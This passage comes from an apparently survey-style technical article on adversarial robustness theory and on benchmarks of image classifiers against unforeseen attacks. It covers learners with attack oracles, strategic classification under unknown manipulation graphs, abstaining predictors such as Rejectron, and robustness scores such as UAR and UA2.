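Under the smaller set, labeling the middle input 1 gives a robust risk of zero, while labeling it 0 gives at least 1/4. Under the larger set, every predictor makes a robust error on either the left or the right input. Labeling the middle input 0 causes the error on the left input, for a risk of 1/4, and labeling it 1 causes the error on the right input, for a risk of 3/4. The sample looks the same under both sets, so whichever label the learner chooses, its robust risk is at least 1/4 above the best possible under one of them.

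No predictor withstands the larger set here, so the maximal fit chooses the smaller one and labels the middle input as 1. Realizability would guarantee that the true set is no more demanding than the chosen one. Without it, the true set may be more demanding, and the learner cannot tell from the sample whether it is.

### Binary search with an attack oracle

A perfect attack oracle supplies the missing information. The learner in Theorem 2 uses it to find the largest part of the sample that some predictor withstands under the true set, and then learns from that part as in the realizable case. It finds this part as follows:

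1. For every subset of the m training examples, compute the maximal fit and the set it withstands. Leave out subsets that no candidate fits.
2. Sort the results from the least to the most demanding set.
3. To test a result, ask the oracle about its predictor on each example in its subset. The result passes if the oracle certifies all of them.
4. Use binary search to find the least demanding set whose result passes.
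5. From there upwards, choose the result with the largest subset.

The binary search works because the oracle certifies every example exactly when the predictor's perturbation set is at least as demanding as the true one. If it is, the predictor also withstands the true set, so the oracle certifies every example. Conversely, if the oracle certifies every example, the true set is one of those that fit the subset. The learner chose the most demanding of these, so its set is at least as demanding as the true one.

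The list has at most 2^m entries, so about m tests are enough, with at most m calls each. Theorem 2 gives a sample complexity of order d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε² and an oracle complexity of order m². Neither depends on the Littlestone dimension, lit, so thresholds at every real number become learnable with an attack oracle. This is consistent with the lower bound of Montasser and colleagues because the candidates in their construction are not ordered. Each step from one candidate to the next enlarges the set around one input and shrinks the set around the other.

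With 1,000 examples, the learner makes up to about a million calls, but it first has to list 2^1,000 subsets. The search is much shorter if the perturbation set belongs to a finite family of N ordered sets. To test a candidate set, the learner runs robust ERM once, keeps the examples on which the resulting predictor is robustly correct, and asks the oracle about the predictor on those examples. Binary search finds a candidate that passes while the next less demanding one, if any, fails. That failure shows that the true set is at least as demanding as the passing candidate, so no larger part of the sample could be realizable under the true set. For 1,024 radii and 1,000 examples, this takes 10 runs of robust ERM and at most 10,000 calls. In the three-input example, a single call about the right input is enough.

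### Several ordered families

A developer may be unsure about the type of perturbation as well as its size. For instance, the true set might consist of balls in one of four norms. An ℓ0 ball limits how many pixels an attacker can change, an ℓ∞ ball limits how much each pixel can change, and ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls limit the total change in different ways. Within each norm, a larger radius is more demanding, but balls in different norms may not be comparable, so the family is a union of four ordered families.

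Theorem 3 covers unions of k ordered families in the realizable case. The learner runs the method of Theorem 1 on each family separately, which produces k predictors. With high probability, the one from the family that contains the true set has a robust risk of at most ε. The learner then treats the k predictors as a small class with a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ k, and uses the oracle to choose a good one. The whole procedure takes on the order of

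$$\frac{d\cdot 2^d\log(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\log k\,\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, and the number of oracle calls is at most of the order of the square of the second term. The final robust risk is at most 3ε.

For small k, the learner can choose among the predictors with fewer oracle calls. With a perfect oracle, the learner can check whether a predictor is robust on any given example, so it can measure the robust error of all k predictors on fresh examples and keep the best. This takes on the order of k·log(k/δ)/ε calls. For four norms, ε = δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1, that is about 350 calls, compared with about 8.2 million from the theorem's bound.

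Lechner and colleagues also extend the result to the agnostic case, where the learner runs the binary search of Theorem 2 once for each family before choosing among the k predictors.

### A family that defeats the oracle

Some natural families are too rich even for a learner with a perfect attack oracle. Observation 3 uses the two-input problem again, in which −3 has the label 1, 3 has the label 0, and a threshold at t labels everything up to t as 1. The adversary can now move inputs at or below 0 by less than a and inputs above 0 by less than b, and the learner doesn't know a or b.

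Suppose a + b = 6. If a = 4 and b = 2, the adversary can move −3 to anything between −7 and 1, and 3 to anything between 1 and 5. The only robust threshold is then 1, and in general it is a − 3. The intervals must exclude their endpoints, since otherwise the adversary could move both inputs to a − 3 and no predictor would be robust. A predictor that is robust for one value of a has a robust risk of at least 0.5 for every other value, so the learner has to find a exactly.

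The oracle can make this impossible in any fixed number of calls. Suppose the learner may make T calls, and a is one of 2^(T+1) equally likely values between 0 and 6. When the learner asks about −3 or 3, the oracle picks a successful attack on that point from the smallest candidate interval that contains one. It returns this attack if the true interval is at least that large, and otherwise certifies robustness. Each call therefore answers one yes-or-no question about a, so by the earlier counting argument, the learner succeeds with probability at most one half.

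Theorem 3 does not apply to this family because no two of its sets are comparable. Increasing the parameter a makes the set around −3 more demanding and the set around 3 less demanding. A union of k ordered families can contain at most k mutually incomparable sets, and this family contains infinitely many. A learner that may abstain can still handle this family, as the next section explains.

### Candidate sets as experts

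Ashkezari also extends the online game to a learner that knows only that U belongs to a finite family of N candidates, which need not be ordered. In this game, the adversary picks each original input and reveals it after the learner's prediction. Let L again be the Littlestone dimension adapted to U, which is the best possible number of mistakes when the learner knows U and the problem is realizable.

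The learner runs one copy of the optimal algorithm for each candidate perturbation set and treats the copies as experts. The copy for the true set makes at most L mistakes. The others may make many more, and the learner doesn't know which copy is the one for the true set.

One way to combine them is a randomized vote that gives more weight to experts with a good record. If L_max is the largest value of L for any candidate, the expected number of mistakes is at most

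$$L_{\max} + O\!\left(\sqrt{L_{\max}\log N} + \log N\right).$$

With L_max = 10, 1,024 candidates and constants set to 1, this is about 25.

This bound is useless if L_max is infinite, which can happen because of a single candidate that isn't the true one. For such cases, Ashkezari uses a deterministic learner that works in phases. Each phase starts with all N experts. The learner follows the majority and removes every expert that makes a mistake. When none are left, a new phase starts. The expert for the true set is wrong at most L times, so there are at most L + 1 phases, and each mistake by the learner removes at least half of the remaining experts. The published bound is (L + 1) log N, where L now belongs to the true set alone. However, this leaves out the mistake that removes the last expert in a phase, and for N = 1 it would be zero. Including that mistake gives a bound of

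$$(L+1)\left(\lfloor \log_2 N\rfloor + 1\right) - 1.$$

For L = 10 and 1,024 candidates, this is 120. Now suppose the class contains a threshold at every real number between 0 and 10, and the two predictors that give every input the same label. Suppose also that there are two candidates. Under the first, the adversary cannot change any input, and under the second, it can replace any input with any other. L is infinite for the first candidate and 1 for the second. If the second is correct, the learner makes at most three mistakes.

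In this game, the learner can always handle a finite family when L is finite for the true set, even though two candidates were enough to defeat a learner that saw only unaltered examples. The online learner has the advantage of seeing altered inputs with their correct labels. In the two-candidate example, it learns the label of the input 0 the first time the adversary uses it. Ashkezari leaves open what happens with structured infinite families, such as balls of every radius, and whether the learner needs to see the original inputs.

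### When people alter their own features

In strategic classification, people change their features to get a favourable decision from a classifier. For example, a loan applicant might open new credit cards to raise their credit score. The possible changes form a manipulation graph, which has an arrow from x to x′ if a person with features x can change them to x′. Let k be the largest number of arrows leaving any one point.

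Suppose that people with a credit score of at least 650 repay their loans, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 20 points without becoming more likely to repay. A bank that approves scores of 670 and above then makes no mistakes, because applicants with scores from 650 to 669 raise them to 670, and applicants below 650 cannot reach 670. The strategic loss is therefore zero. The robust risk is not zero, because it counts an applicant with a score of 655 as an error, since the classifier rejects the original score.

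*Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023) studies graphs from a known family, and its proof adapts the 2019 learner in much the same way as the proof of Theorem 1. Its loss penalises a classifier for wrong decisions, and also when people alter their features and still receive the correct decision. The loss in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) counts only wrong decisions, as in the bank example.

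If the learner knows the graph, it can learn by choosing a predictor with the smallest strategic loss on the sample. Cohen and colleagues show that this takes on the order of d·log k/ε examples in the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors, and that some classes require the log k factor.

### Why fitting a graph to the observed moves fails

Suppose the learner knows only that the true graph is one of N graphs, each with at most k arrows from any point. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, the learner sees a person's original features, announces a classifier, and then sees the altered features and the correct label. During training, it can announce a classifier that approves everything except the person's original features. The person then moves along one of the available arrows, assumed to be picked at random, so the learner sees one arrow per person but not the full list of available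 arrows.

An obvious method, which can fail, is to find a graph that contains every observed arrow, together with a predictor that makes no mistakes on the sample under that graph. In the bank example, the family might contain one graph that lets people raise their scores by up to 20 points and another that lets them raise their scores by up to 100. If 20 is correct, every observed move also fits the graph for 100. Under that graph, approving scores of 750 and above appears perfect. But applicants with scores from 650 to 729 cannot actually reach 750, so the bank rejects people who would have repaid.

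Cohen and colleagues choose, among all the pairs that fit, the one whose graph has the fewest arrows leaving the training points. The maximal fit did the opposite and chose the most demanding set. Under the robust loss, a predictor that withstands a larger set also withstands a smaller one, but under the strategic loss, people who deserve approval may need to move to get it, so overestimating their options harms them.

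Choosing a graph with few arrows works because it limits extra arrows, which never conflict with the data. A person takes each of their true arrows with probability at least 1/k, so graphs that lack many true arrows soon conflict with the data. A graph with no more arrows than the true one has at most as many extra arrows as missing ones, so if it has few missing arrows, it also has few extra ones.

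In the realizable case, the method needs a number of examples of order

$$\frac{d\log(kd)\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log N\,\big(k+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big) + k\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For thresholds with k = 100, N = 100, ε = δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1, this is about 15,800 examples. Increasing the family to 10,000 graphs adds about 9,500. Cohen and colleagues prove that a learner can need (log N)/ε examples even if d = 1 and each person has only one possible move, although in their proof the true graph may depend on the sample. The upper and lower bounds still differ by roughly a factor of k in their dependence on N.

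Without realizability, the family may not have a graph that contains all the observed arrows. The learner then chooses the graph that minimises a weighted sum of the share of observed arrows it lacks and its average number of arrows. This guarantees only that the error is within a factor of order k of the error of the best combination of graph and predictor.

### Mistakes when the learner cannot test first

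In the online version, every wrong decision during learning counts as a mistake, so the learner can no longer announce artificial classifiers just to see how people move. Cohen and colleagues show that the number of mistakes depends heavily on when the learner sees the original features. All the bounds are for the realizable case, and the lower bounds in the last three rows apply to deterministic learners.

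| What the learner knows and sees | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| The graph, and the original features before it commits to a classifier | Order lit·log k, which some classes require |
| The graph, and the original or altered features only afterwards | At most order lit·k·log k; at least lit·(k − 1) for some classes |
| A family of N graphs, the original features beforehand and the altered ones afterwards | At most order lit·k·log k + log N; at least log N/log log N for some families with lit = 1 and k = 1 |
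| A family of N graphs, and both kinds of features only afterwards | At least N − 1 for some families with k = 2 and a class of N predictors |

The factor k in the second row arises because the learner learns less from a wrong approval than from a wrong rejection. The learner takes a weighted vote of experts and approves a set of features if experts with more than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the total weight approve it. When it wrongly rejects someone, it has rejected their original features and up to k alternatives. Experts with at least half the weight must then have rejected every one of these sets, so the learner can reduce those experts' weights. When it wrongly approves someone, it can reduce the weights of only the experts that approved the features it saw, and these experts may hold little more than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the total weight.

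When the graph in the third row is unknown, the learner approves any features that at most half of the remaining graphs allow the person to reach. If approving them is a mistake, the person did reach them, so the learner can discard at least half of the remaining graphs. Such mistakes add only log N to the total. The learner must see the original features first to know where the person starts.

*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) studies a harder version in which the learner never sees the original features. For a known graph, it defines a variant of the Littlestone dimension that equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee in the realizable case. This number can be much smaller than bounds based on k. For example, if everyone can move anywhere, k may be infinite, but a classifier effectively either approves everyone or rejects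 everyone, so one mistake is enough to find out which is right.

For a family of N graphs, each of their experts assumes a particular graph, a list of rounds to learn from, and the original features of the person in each of those rounds. Let M be the number of mistakes that the best predictor in the class makes, L the largest strategic Littlestone dimension for any graph in the family, and D the largest number of arrows that lead into any point. Over T rounds, the regret is at most of order

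$$\Delta\,\big(M + L\,(\log T + \log D) + \log N\big).$$

Here Δ is the largest number of arrows that leave any point once the learner combines all N graphs into one. Δ can be large even if every graph is simple. For example, if each of 1,000 graphs gives a person one possible move, and the moves are all different, Δ is 1,000. The bound then grows at least in proportion to the number of graphs, and the last row of the table shows that this is sometimes unavoidable. In the bank example, each graph lets people raise their scores by up to some number of points, so the combined graph is the one that allows the largest increase. Adding smaller graphs to the family therefore increases only the log N term.

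## Does abstaining remove the need to know the perturbations?

For some families of perturbation sets, even a perfect attack oracle is not enough, because the predictor has to label every input the adversary might produce. Lechner and colleagues therefore also study predictors that may abstain. Their abstention loss on an example (x, y) is 1 in either of two cases, and 0 otherwise:

- The predictor outputs anything other than y on the unaltered input x. Abstaining on x counts as an error.
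- The predictor gives a wrong label to some permitted perturbation in U(x). Abstaining on an altered input costs nothing.

The predictor receives only the input, with no indication of whether anyone has altered it. To keep the loss low, it must abstain only on inputs that are rare in unaltered data.

### Answering only where two predictors agree

In the family that defeated the oracle, the adversary can move −3 (label 1) by less than a and 3 (label 0) by less than b. The abstaining learner trains two predictors, each for an extreme case:

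- **Only −3 can move.** The maximal fit labels everything below 3 as 1.
- **Only 3 can move.** The maximal fit labels everything up to −3 as 1 and the rest as 0.

The combined predictor answers only where these two agree. It outputs 1 up to −3, outputs 0 from 3 upwards, and abstains in between. Both unaltered inputs get the right label, and abstaining on an altered input between them adds no loss. The adversary cannot move −3 as far as 3, or 3 as far as −3, because each point also occurs unaltered with the opposite label and no predictor could then be robust. The abstention loss is therefore zero for every a and b that make the problem realizable.

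The learner with an oracle had to find *a* exactly. The abstaining learner never labels the inputs between −3 and 3, so it doesn't need to know *a*. Lechner and colleagues state this as Observation 4.

The method also works for other data. If the combined predictor abstains on an unaltered input, the two predictors disagree there, so one of them is wrong. If it mislabels an altered input, both are wrong, including the one trained for alterations of the input it came from. So if each predictor has a robust risk of at most ε/2 for its own case, the abstention loss is at most ε.

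Theorem 4 extends this to a union of k ordered families in the realizable case. The learner computes one predictor per family and answers only where all k agree. One family contains the true set, and its predictor protects against wrong labels on altered inputs. The others only need to be accurate on unaltered data, so that they rarely cause an abstention there. For balls of unknown radius in one of four norms, this learner needs no oracle calls. The number of examples is of order

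$$\frac{d\cdot 2^d\, k^2 \log(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The factor k² arises because the proof adds up the disagreements of all pairs of predictors. The argument used above for two predictors would reduce it to k, since abstaining on an unaltered input requires at least one of the k predictors to be wrong there.

### The disagreement coefficient

A learner that can abstain sometimes needs no family of candidate perturbation sets. It keeps every predictor in the class H that fits the training sample and answers only where they all agree. In the realizable case, some predictor h* in H is correct under every permitted perturbation, and h* also fits the sample. Any unanimous answer therefore matches that of h* and is correct, even on altered inputs. The learner never uses the perturbation set U, and its only possible errors are abstentions on unaltered inputs.

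How often it abstains depends on how widely the remaining predictors spread their disagreements. Let B(h*, r) contain the predictors in H that differ from h* on at most a fraction r of unaltered inputs, and let DIS be the set of inputs on which at least two members of a collection disagree. The disagreement coefficient is

$$\theta = \sup_{0<r<1} \frac{\Pr\left[x \in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\right]}{r}.$$

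For thresholds, a predictor within r of h* has its threshold to the left or right of the correct one, with at most a fraction r of the data in between. Together, these predictors disagree on at most a fraction r of the data on each side of the correct threshold, so θ is at most 2.

Theorem 5 covers every class for which the VC dimension d is finite and θ is bounded over all distributions. The proof has three steps:

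1. Given enough examples, every predictor that fits the sample has an ordinary error of at most ε/θ.
2. All these predictors therefore lie in B(h*, ε/θ). By the definition of θ, they disagree on at most θ · ε/θ = ε of unaltered inputs.
3. The learner abstains on at most this fraction of unaltered inputs and makes no other errors.

The stated number of examples is of order

$$\frac{\theta^2\left(d+\log(1/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

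For thresholds with ε = δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1, this is about 6,400 examples. A direct calculation gives only 148, because the learner needs one example close to the true threshold on each side. In the earlier example on the line, the learner abstains between 3.8 and 6.4. This gap contains 7.5% of unaltered inputs, so the abstention loss is 0.075 whether the adversary can shift inputs by 0.1 or by 1.

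Many simple classes have an infinite coefficient. Suppose each predictor labels one interval of the line 1 and everything else 0. If the correct interval contains a small fraction w of the data, θ is about 1/w. If it contains no data, every very short interval is almost correct, and together these intervals cover the line, so θ is infinite. Halfspaces in the plane have the same problem when the data lie on a circle, since a line can cut off a short arc anywhere. Theorem 5 therefore does not cover linear classifiers, even with only two features.

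Abstention can still work when the coefficient is infinite. For intervals, it works after a small change to the learner, which now outputs 0 everywhere if the sample contains no 1s. In that case, inputs labeled 1 are probably rare, and perturbed versions of inputs labeled 0 must keep that label. If the sample does contain 1s, every interval that fits it includes all of them, so these intervals disagree only in the gap on each side of the 1s.

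Lechner and colleagues generalise both results in Theorem 6. It applies whenever a learner can produce a collection of predictors that rarely disagree on unaltered data and that includes a nearly optimal predictor for each candidate set. The learner then achieves a low abstention loss by answering only where all the predictors agree. The collection has k members in Theorem 4, and in Theorem 5 it contains every predictor that fits the sample.

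### Arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the perturbation set altogether. It gives the example of spammers who get explicit pictures past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them, a change that no small perturbation set would include. In the paper's model, the learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P and an unlabelled batch of n test inputs. An adversary who knows P, the training data and the trained classifier may choose the whole batch. As in exact-in-the-ball robustness, the correct label of a test input is the one given by the true labelling f, which belongs to a class of VC dimension d.

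The learner must keep both its rate of wrong labels on the test batch and its rate of abstentions on fresh inputs from P low. It must be allowed to abstain because the training data may contain no information about some test inputs. It also needs to see the batch before deciding where to abstain. Otherwise, an adversary who finds a single input that the learner mislabels can fill the batch with copies of it.

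Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h that fits the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction e of the batch, counting only inputs that the predictor still answers.
3. If such a c exists, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

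Step 2 is an ERM problem. The learner labels the training inputs as h does and weights them heavily, gives the test inputs the opposite of h's labels, and looks for the best fit.

When the algorithm stops, h mislabels at most a fraction e of the batch. The true labelling f agrees with h on the training examples, so if h mislabelled more than that, f would qualify as c and the algorithm would continue.

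The abstentions on ordinary data are also limited. Each round removes more than a fraction e of the batch, so there are at most 1/e rounds. No removed region contains a training example, so a fresh input from P lands in one of them with probability of order d/(en), up to logarithmic factors. Setting e to about √(d/n) makes both rates of order √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning achieves d/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a 1% rate with d = 10 takes 100,000 examples here, compared with 1,000 in ordinary learning.

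Label noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η on both the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee rates below order √η. With η = 1%, that is about 10%.

A second version, URejectron, uses no labels to decide where to abstain. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but often disagree on the batch. Developers can combine it with any separately trained classifier, but it needs a stronger optimisation procedure and may abstain unnecessarily. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple form of it on handwritten lower-case letters. In one test they repeated the classifier's mistakes many times, and in another they mixed in capital letters. The predictor was highly accurate on the inputs it answered, and most of those it rejected were adversarial inputs or capitals.

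### How hard is the computation?

Rejectron requires ERM even when no classifier in the class fits the data perfectly, which can be much harder than fitting clean data. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces ERM with reliable learning, in which the learner must avoid one kind of mistake, such as false alarms, while making as few of the other kind as possible.

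Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains a classifier and splits the inputs by predicted label. Within each part, it trains further classifiers to recognise test inputs that are clearly unlike the training data, and it abstains on those. Training these further classifiers is a reliable-learning problem, because a false alarm would make the algorithm abstain on an ordinary input.

The split is necessary. Suppose the class consists of halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, and the training data lie on two opposite points, u and −u. If the test data include a second opposite pair, v and −v, the learner has to abstain on that pair because the training labels don't determine its labels. But no halfspace in the class separates u and −u from v and −v. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a halfspace can separate those two points.

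Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient method for arbitrary test inputs yields an efficient reliable learner. Learning in this model appears to be harder than learning from clean labels and easier than learning from noisy ones. Parity functions are efficiently learnable in this model, although nobody has an efficient algorithm for learning them from noisy labels. Conjunctions are easy to learn from clean labels, but an efficient learner for them in this model would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning an OR of several conjunctions.

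Every conjunction is a halfspace, so an efficient method for halfspaces that worked for every training distribution would solve the same problem. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) describes its algorithms for halfspaces and other basic classes as the first complete ones that scale well with the number of features. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the approach to imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's actions and abstaining means handing control to the expert.

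### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of random inputs into which an adversary can inject any number of its own. The learner answers or abstains on each input and then sees the correct label, but never finds out which inputs the adversary injected. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was random.

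For thresholds, the task is easy if the learner knows the distribution of the random inputs. Let p be the probability that a random input falls in the gap between the nearest examples with different labels, and suppose there are T rounds. While p is above 1/T, the learner chooses the answer that, if wrong, would leave the less probable part of the gap, so each mistake at least halves p. Once p is 1/T or less, the learner abstains throughout the gap, where it can expect at most one random input in T rounds. Over a million rounds, it makes at most 20 mistakes and, on average, at most one abstention that counts against it. If it always had to answer, the adversary could force a mistake in every round.

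For a general class, Goel and colleagues replace p with the probability that k random inputs can still receive every possible combination of labels from the predictors that remain. They work through the values of k from d down to 1, which leads to order d² log T mistakes. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine all values of k in one weighted sum. Their learner makes at most

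$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes and on average at most two costly abstentions. For d = 10 and a million rounds, this allows 480 mistakes.

Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) notes that naively estimating the necessary probabilities would take a number of samples that grows like T to a power of order d. It also proves that without knowing the distribution, the total error must be at least of order √T for some class of VC dimension 1.

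Each classifier in their class labels the nodes on one path through a tree +1 and all other nodes −1. With a million rounds, the stream has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. The inputs in each block are random children of one node on the path, and only one of that node's 1,000 children is labeled +1. One block, chosen at random, contains the genuine random inputs, and the adversary injects the other 999 blocks. The learner cannot tell which block is genuine. If it always abstains, only its 1,000 abstentions in the genuine block count against it. If it answers −1 until it sees the positive child, it makes a mistake in about 63% of the blocks, or about 630 mistakes.

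For halfspaces in the plane, Edelman and Goel achieve a total error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with a total error that grows roughly like T^(3/4), assuming the adversary fixes all its injections in advance. Under the same assumption, Blanchard and colleagues reduce the total to order √(dT), which is the best possible. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, their learner makes order T^α mistakes and order d·T^(1−α) abstentions on random inputs. With d = 1 and a million rounds, limiting mistakes to about 100 means about 10,000 such abstentions. Nearly the same rates hold if the learner never sees the correct label of an input it declines.

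An adversary who reacts to the learner is harder to handle. For linear classifiers with p features, Blanchard and colleagues' bound on the number of mistakes over T rounds includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. With two features, a million rounds and constants set to 1, this term is about 16 million, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such an adversary.

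All these results also assume correct labels. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) analyses a learner for thresholds with noisy labels and corrects errors in the arguments of Goel and colleagues.

### What does a refusal cost?

All these guarantees allow the predictor to refuse every altered input. Montasser and colleagues raise this point about the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, and contrast it with their own predictors, which always answer. In the two-input problem with a = 4 and b = 2, an attacker can move −3 to −2.9 and 3 to 2.9. The threshold at 1 would label both correctly, but the abstaining predictor refuses both. Its abstention loss is zero even though tiny changes have stopped it from answering.

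Goldwasser and colleagues bound the refusal rate when most of the test data are ordinary. The refusal rate on test inputs exceeds the rate on ordinary data by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker replaces a tenth of the inputs, the refusal rate rises by at most about ten percentage points. If the attacker can alter every input, the distance can reach 1, and the bound no longer limits refusals.

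Whether this matters depends on what happens after the learner abstains. Blanchard and colleagues give an example in which abstaining does little harm. A processor predicts which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. If it abstains, it waits for the program to reach that point, as a processor without branch prediction would. Goel and colleagues argue that a doctor faced with unfamiliar symptoms should decline to diagnose rather than guess, and that a self-driving car in unfamiliar conditions should hand control to the driver. Handing over control is safe only if the driver is ready. Yu and Blanchard suggest human review, which works until an attacker sends more altered inputs than the reviewers can handle.

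The value of abstaining also depends on whose input the attacker alters. A spammer who disguises a picture gains nothing if the filter refuses to pass it, but someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign harms other people even if the car only declines to read the sign. In the second case, refusals should carry a penalty, which removes some of abstention's advantage. For candidates A and B in the earlier two-input example, the attacker can alter half the data. If the penalty for a refusal is more than half the penalty for a wrong label, choosing between the two robust thresholds by tossing a coin has a lower expected penalty than abstaining.

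A predictor that abstains on unfamiliar inputs could also refuse far more often on people who are poorly represented in its training data, even when nobody has altered their pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method in such cases, as with commercial systems that infer gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more diverse training data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

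## Do image classifiers resist attacks they were not trained on?

Training an image classifier against one kind of attack usually gives it some resistance to other kinds, but an attacker who can choose among several kinds still fools it on most images. In the experiments that show this, researchers run adversarial training with one attack, then run different attacks on the test images and report the robust accuracy, which is the percentage of attacked images that the network still labels correctly. The clean accuracy is the percentage for unaltered images. The attacks can miss alterations that would fool the network, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the reported one.

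### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and tested them with eight attacks. Three of these limit the size of the change, measured by the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm. Elastic warps the picture, and JPEG alters the numbers that encode it in a compressed file. Fog, Snow and Gabor lay a pattern over the picture and adjust the pattern until the network makes a mistake.

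An attack's success depends on how much distortion it may use. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each network M at six distortion sizes. They compared its accuracy with the best that adversarial training against the same attack A had achieved, which they call ATA:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

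A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained specifically against A. The last column below averages the scores for the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
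| ℓ∞, size 16, and ℓ2, size 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training against larger ℓ∞ distortions raised the score against ℓ∞ but eventually lowered the average for the other attacks. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would choose the network trained at size 32 over the one trained at size 4, although the size-32 network is worse against the six other attacks. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice as much computation as training against ℓ2 alone and improved the average by only 0.2. Networks trained on the attack used to test them scored above 80 in every case.

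Testing at a single distortion size can also mislead. One ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist the Elastic attack when the warping was slight, but failed when the warping was stronger.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rewrote the paper in 2023 under the same title, with nineteen attacks and the full ImageNet data set of 1,000 classes. Their score, UA2, is the average accuracy against eight of these attacks at medium distortion. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor come from the earlier version. The four new ones overlay rings like wood grain, overlay coloured polygons ("Kaleidoscope"), shift the colours in horizontal bands, or pixelate parts of the picture. The attacker has full access to the network. Developers must not train on the eight test attacks but can use the other eleven to tune a defence. A study with human viewers checked that the altered pictures kept their meaning.

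| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) | Lowest of the eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

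ResNet-50 is an older design than the last three networks. DINOv2, which had the highest score, was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large has an ℓ∞ accuracy of zero but a higher UA2 than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. This comparison mixes the effects of design, size and training data. The three ResNet-50s differ only in training, and among them adversarial training clearly helps.

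UA2 is an average, but a real attacker can use whichever attack works best. Accuracy against such an attacker is at most the figure in the last column. For the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50, that figure is 0.3%, because the model misclassifies almost every image altered by Kaleidoscope.

Kaufmann and colleagues also found that adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns, improves ℓ∞ training with little extra computation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it raises UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone gives a UA2 of only 15.0%.

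A similar gap appears outside image classification. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests programs that detect attacks in network traffic. Their detection rate was 23.5 to 71.8 percentage points higher under small perturbations than on attack families left out of training. Those families are new kinds of malicious traffic rather than altered copies of known examples, so the comparison with images is loose.

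### Training against several attacks at once

A developer could train against many attacks in the hope of covering the unknown one. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to some types of perturbation must reduce robustness to others. They found similar trade-offs on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

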